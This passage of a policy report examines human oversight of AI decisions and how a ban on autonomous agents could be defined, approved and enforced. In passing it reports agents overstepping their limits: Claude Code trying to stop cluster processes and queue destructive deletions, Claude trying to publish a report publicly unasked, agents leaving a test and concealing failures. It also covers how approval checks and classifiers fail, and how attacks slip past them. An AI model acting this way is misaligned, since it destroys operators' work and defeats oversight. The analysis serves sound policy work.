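US policy on nuclear weapons is stricter and explicitly covers advice. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. The month before, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These policy statements carry no penalties, and nobody outside either government can easily check whether they are followed.

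Keeping a person involved in a decision helps most when that person has a reason to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An officer who knew only what the computer displayed would have had little reason to doubt it.

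### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over who should set such limits. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Amodei refused to drop the two restrictions. He said current frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for defence. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine.

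The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, so the company remained barred from Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

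The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. That is reasonable as a general principle, since a supplier answers to its shareholders. But a company knows its product's weaknesses, and nobody would expect an engine maker to certify an engine for a flight it thought unsafe.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This wording restricts less than Anthropic's did, because Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite the directive. OpenAI answered that its models would run only on cloud servers, not inside weapons, which it considered a stronger safeguard than wording alone. That would keep a model out of a drone's own computer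 but would not prevent the model from recommending targets.

### How often people accept wrong advice

All these rules assume that a person will notice at least some of the machine's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this by having 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that watched the instruments and was set up to make some mistakes. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments could not. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

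Professionals make similar errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
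| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to resist it, but they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. That group had only five radiologists, so the last row is a rough estimate.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Part of the problem may be that people trust advice whatever its source, and replacing Heron with a human adviser would not fix that.

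### When a person's approval is a real check

The reviewer needs enough time to check each decision. If carefully checking a proposed firing or other disciplinary decision takes ten minutes, one person can check 48 in an eight-hour day. A company whose software proposed 1,000 such decisions a day would need 21 reviewers. A rule that required real checks would therefore slow the use of AI without changing the model, and would give the company an incentive to shorten the checks.

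The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system. A manager can check the leave records, and an intelligence officer can check other surveillance. Heron's own summary of the reasons for its recommendation is a poor substitute, because it may repeat the original mistake in persuasive language.

Competence includes knowing how the system fails. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile, and the battery shot it down near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A short course may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft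 and found that those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to rely on it too much.

Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. European data protection regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Formal authority is not enough if a manager has to write a page to reject a recommendation but only click to accept it, or if the company counts rejections against the manager's productivity.

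An employer or regulator can measure whether the check works by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong. Airport security tests screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Suppose 50 of Heron's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a test shows that reviewers catch a fifth of such errors. Reviewers would then sign off on about 40 wrongful decisions. None of the three main rules on firing, automated decisions or weapons sets a minimum catch rate.

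### When human review does harm

Requiring human approval can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person usually lowered performance, because people overruled good advice as well as bad.

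Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found much the same among 180 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The AI alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average and made them slower. The researchers concluded that hospitals would often do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

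Waiting for a person to decide can be dangerous. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is why the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences from senior review. In less urgent cases, human review mostly adds expense and delay, but a lender that has to pay someone to check every small loan may stop offering small loans.

These results are a good reason not to require a person for every decision, though they mostly measure accuracy on tasks with a known right answer. Whether a worker deserves to be fired is partly a question of fairness, and the worker may have an explanation that is not in any record. A person can listen to it and take responsibility for the decision.

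Legislators could often let AI decide first and guarantee a human review to anyone who objects, as the GDPR already does for automated decisions needed for a contract or based on consent. Reviewers would have fewer cases and more time for each, although people who did not know they could object would get no review. Reviewing afterward works for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant it, but any review of a missile target has to come before the strike, which cannot be reversed.

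## What a ban on autonomous deployment would have to cover

The rules on human decisions each apply to one kind of decision, such as dismissing a worker or refusing a loan. A general ban on autonomous deployment would cover any outside action that no person had approved. Companies could still train models and sell them to give advice. Legislators would have to decide what counts as an outside action, what counts as approval, and whether the ban applies inside the companies that build the models.

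### The case for a ban

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make the strongest published case. They sort AI systems into five levels, according to how much of a program's course the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to enter into it.
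4. The model carries out many steps and decides when to stop, using functions that people provided.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They call only the fifth level fully autonomous, and then examine how more autonomy affects each of 14 values. They find that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, though the benefits for efficiency and helpfulness can grow too. Their security argument is the most specific. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code, which can create breaches that nobody foresaw.

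Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend agents that leave people some control. They acknowledge the opposing view that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help end hunger or climate change, but reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

The paper relies on product descriptions and earlier research and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Its main historical example is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different systems. This example supports keeping a person in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic, but it is weak evidence against letting an agent write and run a program that renames files.

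The paper also defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, but in the text it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes a short test program and runs it in a sandbox meets the first definition but not the second. A law that used the first definition would prohibit most coding agents.

### Ability, permission and effects

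Scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

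On this scale, autonomy is the developer's choice, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while one with only a calculator can have a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues also show why a ban could not simply draw its line between approver and observer. An agent that can earn money by itself after one click from its user is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click.

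A law could define a banned agent by its ability, its permissions or the effects of its actions. A definition based on ability would apply before anyone gives the agent a dangerous job. But nearly every frontier model can write code, and an engineer can quickly give it a way to run that code. A law based only on ability would therefore ban Heron even as a chat assistant. It would also miss a simple program that can't write code but has authority to sell a company's shares.

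If a ban defined autonomous agents by their permissions, an agent would be illegal if someone had allowed it to take outside actions without approval. An inspector could check this in the agent's settings before anything went wrong. However, agents can exceed their permissions, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did when they left their test. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines how permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records, compress files and upload files to a public website could publish the records by doing all three in turn.

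A definition based on effects covers these cases whatever the settings were. But nobody can observe an effect until the agent has acted, so this definition is more useful for punishing harm than for preventing it. It also needs a minimum threshold, because even opening a web page sends a request to someone else's computer. The most workable law would probably ban certain permissions and make companies report and pay for unapproved effects.

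### One coding agent in four set-ups

Suppose an online pharmacy uses Heron to maintain its website's code. Merging a change adds it to the shared code, and releasing the change puts it on the live site.

| What Heron does | Definition by the model's ability | Definition by permission | Definition by effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests changes that an engineer types in | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
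| Edits and tests an isolated copy | Banned | Allowed | Allowed unless something gets out |
| Merges each change after an engineer approves it | Banned | Allowed | Allowed if the approved change is the one that runs |
| Merges and releases changes by itself | Banned | Banned | Banned from the first release |

The first column is the same for all four set-ups because they all use the same model. A law based on both the model and its tools would allow the first set-up, in which Heron cannot run anything.

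Suppose Heron's developer also uses the agent in its own laboratory to edit the code that trains Heron's successor. The definition by ability gives the same results as before. The other two definitions depend on what "outside" means. If "outside" means outside the company, all four set-ups are legal, even if Heron rewrites the training code and starts the run with nobody watching. If it means outside the agent's own workspace, the fourth set-up is banned in the laboratory too.

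The second meaning is better, because agents can do serious damage without affecting anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips, but an automated check blocked the commands.

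### Internal use, training and AI research

A ban that applied only to customers' agents would give companies another reason to keep their best agents for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that, even without such a ban, companies may release less to gain an advantage over competitors. Kwon and Casper suggest that obligations could depend on what an internal system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would struggle to verify those facts. A limit on the total computation a company uses to run a model internally would be easier to verify, but it would restrict harmless work as much as dangerous work.

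Internal agents also change gradually. An agent might start the year correcting spelling in code comments and control a computing cluster by summer, with no clear date of deployment. A law could treat each new permission as a new deployment that requires approval, but this would burden engineers who change an agent's tools several times a day.

Nobody can approve every step of a reinforcement learning run or a large test, because agents take far too many. The law could let agents act freely in a closed environment and require a person's approval for anything that leaves it. Feng and colleagues accept that a closed environment may justify even full autonomy. OpenAI moved in this direction when it changed to training without live internet access. Tests would lose some realism, since testers would have to build imitation banks and shops. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an accidental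 escape is an offence. If it is, companies have a strong reason to isolate agents properly, but also a reason to conceal escapes.

For AI research, the law could require a person to approve each new training run and each change to the code that trains frontier models. Unlike Amodei's proposed waiting period, this requirement would never expire. It would slow research if it covered small experiments, because agents could propose more in a day than researchers had time to check. A compute threshold would let small experiments go ahead without approval, so researchers would only have to review large runs. But agents can discover better training methods in small experiments, so the threshold would let part of recursive self-improvement continue.

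### What counts as approval

Read literally, the ban would require a person to approve every outside action. Coding agents already use similar approvals. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

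Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. This result is a calculation, but an Anthropic experiment with people points the same way. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

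*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

The law could accept one approval for thousands of actions if the reviewer sees all of them before any takes effect. The software would then have to carry out exactly what the reviewer saw, since what it executes can differ from what was approved. Heron could work through the night under this rule, but the pharmacy's website would not change until someone approved the changes in the morning.

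Approval by another AI is a harder question, because the AI may be a better reviewer than a person. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, people caught 143 and the classifier caught 937. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

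These are the company's figures for its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. The classifier also missed 7 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it. Even so, a law that accepted only human approval would prohibit the check that worked better in this experiment. Legislators could let an AI system block any action and approve reversible ones, and require a person to approve the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

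Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a person or an AI that requests an agent's services. If a law copied that definition, one agent could assign work to a hundred others and approve all of it as their user. The law should say "person" instead, and let an agent pass on only the permissions that a person has given it. Each assigned task would need a record that leads back to that person. This would slow down large groups of agents, and it would not settle who is responsible when agents influence one another in other ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents trigger each other's behaviour, because several owners, users and designers may each have contributed.

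### After the sale

A company might sell Heron only as an adviser, and a customer might then connect it to a payment system. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate lapses when someone changes the agent's tools or surroundings. Under a ban, a customer who added the payment tool would have to apply for a new certificate and would become responsible for what the agent does. A large bank could manage this more easily than a shop with three employees, although the certifying body could ease the burden by handling small changes quickly.

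The law could instead require developers to watch for such changes, but developers can see only part of what their customers do. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it cannot reliably tell which of a customer's separate requests belong to the same agent session. It also can't see whether a person reviews the agent's work afterwards, or whether a trade that Claude orders is real. To enforce a ban, Anthropic would need to monitor its customers much more closely.

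When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see how the model is used, because anyone can run it on their own machines and connect it to free agent software. A ban could still apply to whoever operates the agent, and banks or website hosts could require customers to declare automated accounts. Companies with a reputation to lose would mostly comply, but criminals would not, and a website often can't distinguish an agent from a person using a browser. Forbidding developers to publish weights would be more effective, but it would also deny them to people who want to use the model only for advice.

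Some defensive actions can't wait for a person to approve them. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds during its first minute, and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A person who needed two minutes to approve each response would have been too slow to help. The law could let an organisation authorise agents in advance to take certain actions on its own network, such as disconnecting a computer or suspending an account, if a person reviews them soon afterwards. It should not let agents attack the machines that an intrusion seems to come from, because those often belong to other victims. Attackers might still trick a defensive agent into disconnecting a hospital's computers, so some machines would need to be exempt from automatic disconnection.

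### Developer, deployer or user

Three parties could be liable for an agent's actions: the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put it to work, and the user who gave it the task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against placing every obligation on one of them, because none controls the whole chain. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) finds that American tort law, which covers compensation for harm, tends to hold the user liable while the user controls the output. For fully autonomous systems, liability depends instead on what the manufacturer could have foreseen.

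Contracts are simpler because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order that an agent places within the scope of its task binds the deployer. Europe has no special statute for the harder cases, since the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

In the pharmacy example, suppose Heron releases a faulty change overnight and patients receive the wrong doses. The pharmacy, as the deployer, broke the ban if it let Heron release code by itself, and should normally pay. The developer should pay if its approval screen did not work, or if it sold Heron with automatic release switched on. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer can't blame a user for failing to intervene if the developer's design hid what other agents were doing. An engineer who gave Heron an ordinary task should rarely be liable unless they deliberately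 got around the controls.

Legislators should also decide who pays for any fault that a jury assigns to the AI itself, since the AI has no money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), some mock jurors assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the law treats the AI like the deployer's employee, the deployer pays for 55 per cent of the loss. If jurors divide the AI's 15 per cent among the others in proportion to their own fault, the deployer bears about 47 per cent, the user 41 and the victim 12. On a loss of $1 million, the victim would receive $900,000 under the first rule but about $882,000 under the second, for the same conduct.

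A simpler approach is to name the responsible party in advance. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends definitions like the one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which designates an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" for each vehicle. Every agent permitted to act outside its workspace could likewise have a company named as responsible for it.

### Records and inspections

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are adopting a common pattern. The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. To prove compliance with a ban, a deployer would need to keep:

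- the version of the model and the tools connected to it at the time;
- every permission, with the name of the person who granted it;
- the exact action the agent proposed and what the reviewer saw;
- the decision, and how long the reviewer took;
- the action that the software carried out;
- for agents working under other agents, the person at the start of the chain.

A regulator should not rely on the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend checking such accounts against raw logs of actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures. The deployer could alter its logs too, so an inspector should compare them with other organisations' records. If a bank recorded 900 payments by Heron and the pharmacy has approvals for only 700, someone has to explain the other 200. Inspectors could also look for reviewers who approve long changes within seconds.

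The regulator first has to know which organisations to inspect. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with internal systems, in which officials need information to show that the law covers a company but can't demand that information until they have shown that it does. New York's RAISE Act partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, but it doesn't require them to list their internal systems. A ban could require that list and let inspectors visit without notice.

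Employees might know of violations that don't appear in any log. California's law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who is told to approve everything may not have that responsibility, so a ban would need to protect more employees. Detailed records also have a drawback for staff, because measuring how attentively people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out.

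### The economic objection

Many people already depend on agents. Anthropic found in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Some companies now think full autonomy has a clear benefit, though Mitchell and colleagues saw none in 2025. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents run research overnight and return finished code for review in the morning. Agents that needed approval for each step could not do this unless someone was awake to give it.

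Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives a rough idea of how much work a ban would affect. The company used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half were software engineering. About 73 per cent of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

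By these figures, at least 270,000 of a million actions had no visible human involvement, while about 8,000 could not be undone. A ban on autonomous action would therefore affect more than 30 times as many actions as a ban limited to irreversible ones. The number of autonomous actions could be lower than 270,000, because some of these actions stayed in a sandbox or had a reviewer whom Anthropic could not see. It could also be higher, because being "involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than approving each action. The data were also collected before auto mode became the default, which probably made unapproved actions more common.

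The objection is strongest for routine programming, where engineers can usually test a change and undo it. It is weaker in medicine or finance, where an error could do much more harm. Stopping autonomous use in these fields would also disrupt less existing work, because each accounted for at most a few per cent of the actions.

### Narrower bans

A ban by sector could forbid autonomous action in areas such as hospitals, power grids and weapons. Each sector already has regulators who know what an error would do. However, an agent used in one sector can affect another. A coding agent at a software supplier could break a hospital's system even if the hospital used no agents. The ban would also have to count AI research as a sector to cover recursive self-improvement.

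Another option is to require human approval only for irreversible or high-impact actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can block some dangerous actions outright, approve low-risk ones automatically and send everything else to a person. If few requests reach the reviewer, they have time to read them. Sorting the actions is difficult, because deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and an ordinary upload is irreversible if the file is secret and the website is public.

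Legislators could also bar companies from giving agents the authority to spend above a set amount, publish confidential data, widen their own permissions or start a large training run without a person's approval. Companies could comply by changing their settings, and inspectors could check those settings quickly. Anthropic already has a similar rule for data leaks. Its classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

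Such a list would still need software to enforce it, because an agent that can't do something one way may try another. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Nobody had asked Claude to publish the report, and a classifier blocked the attempt. A law that banned only giving an agent permission to publish would have helped if the company had removed Claude's access to public sites, but not if Claude had needed that access for other work.
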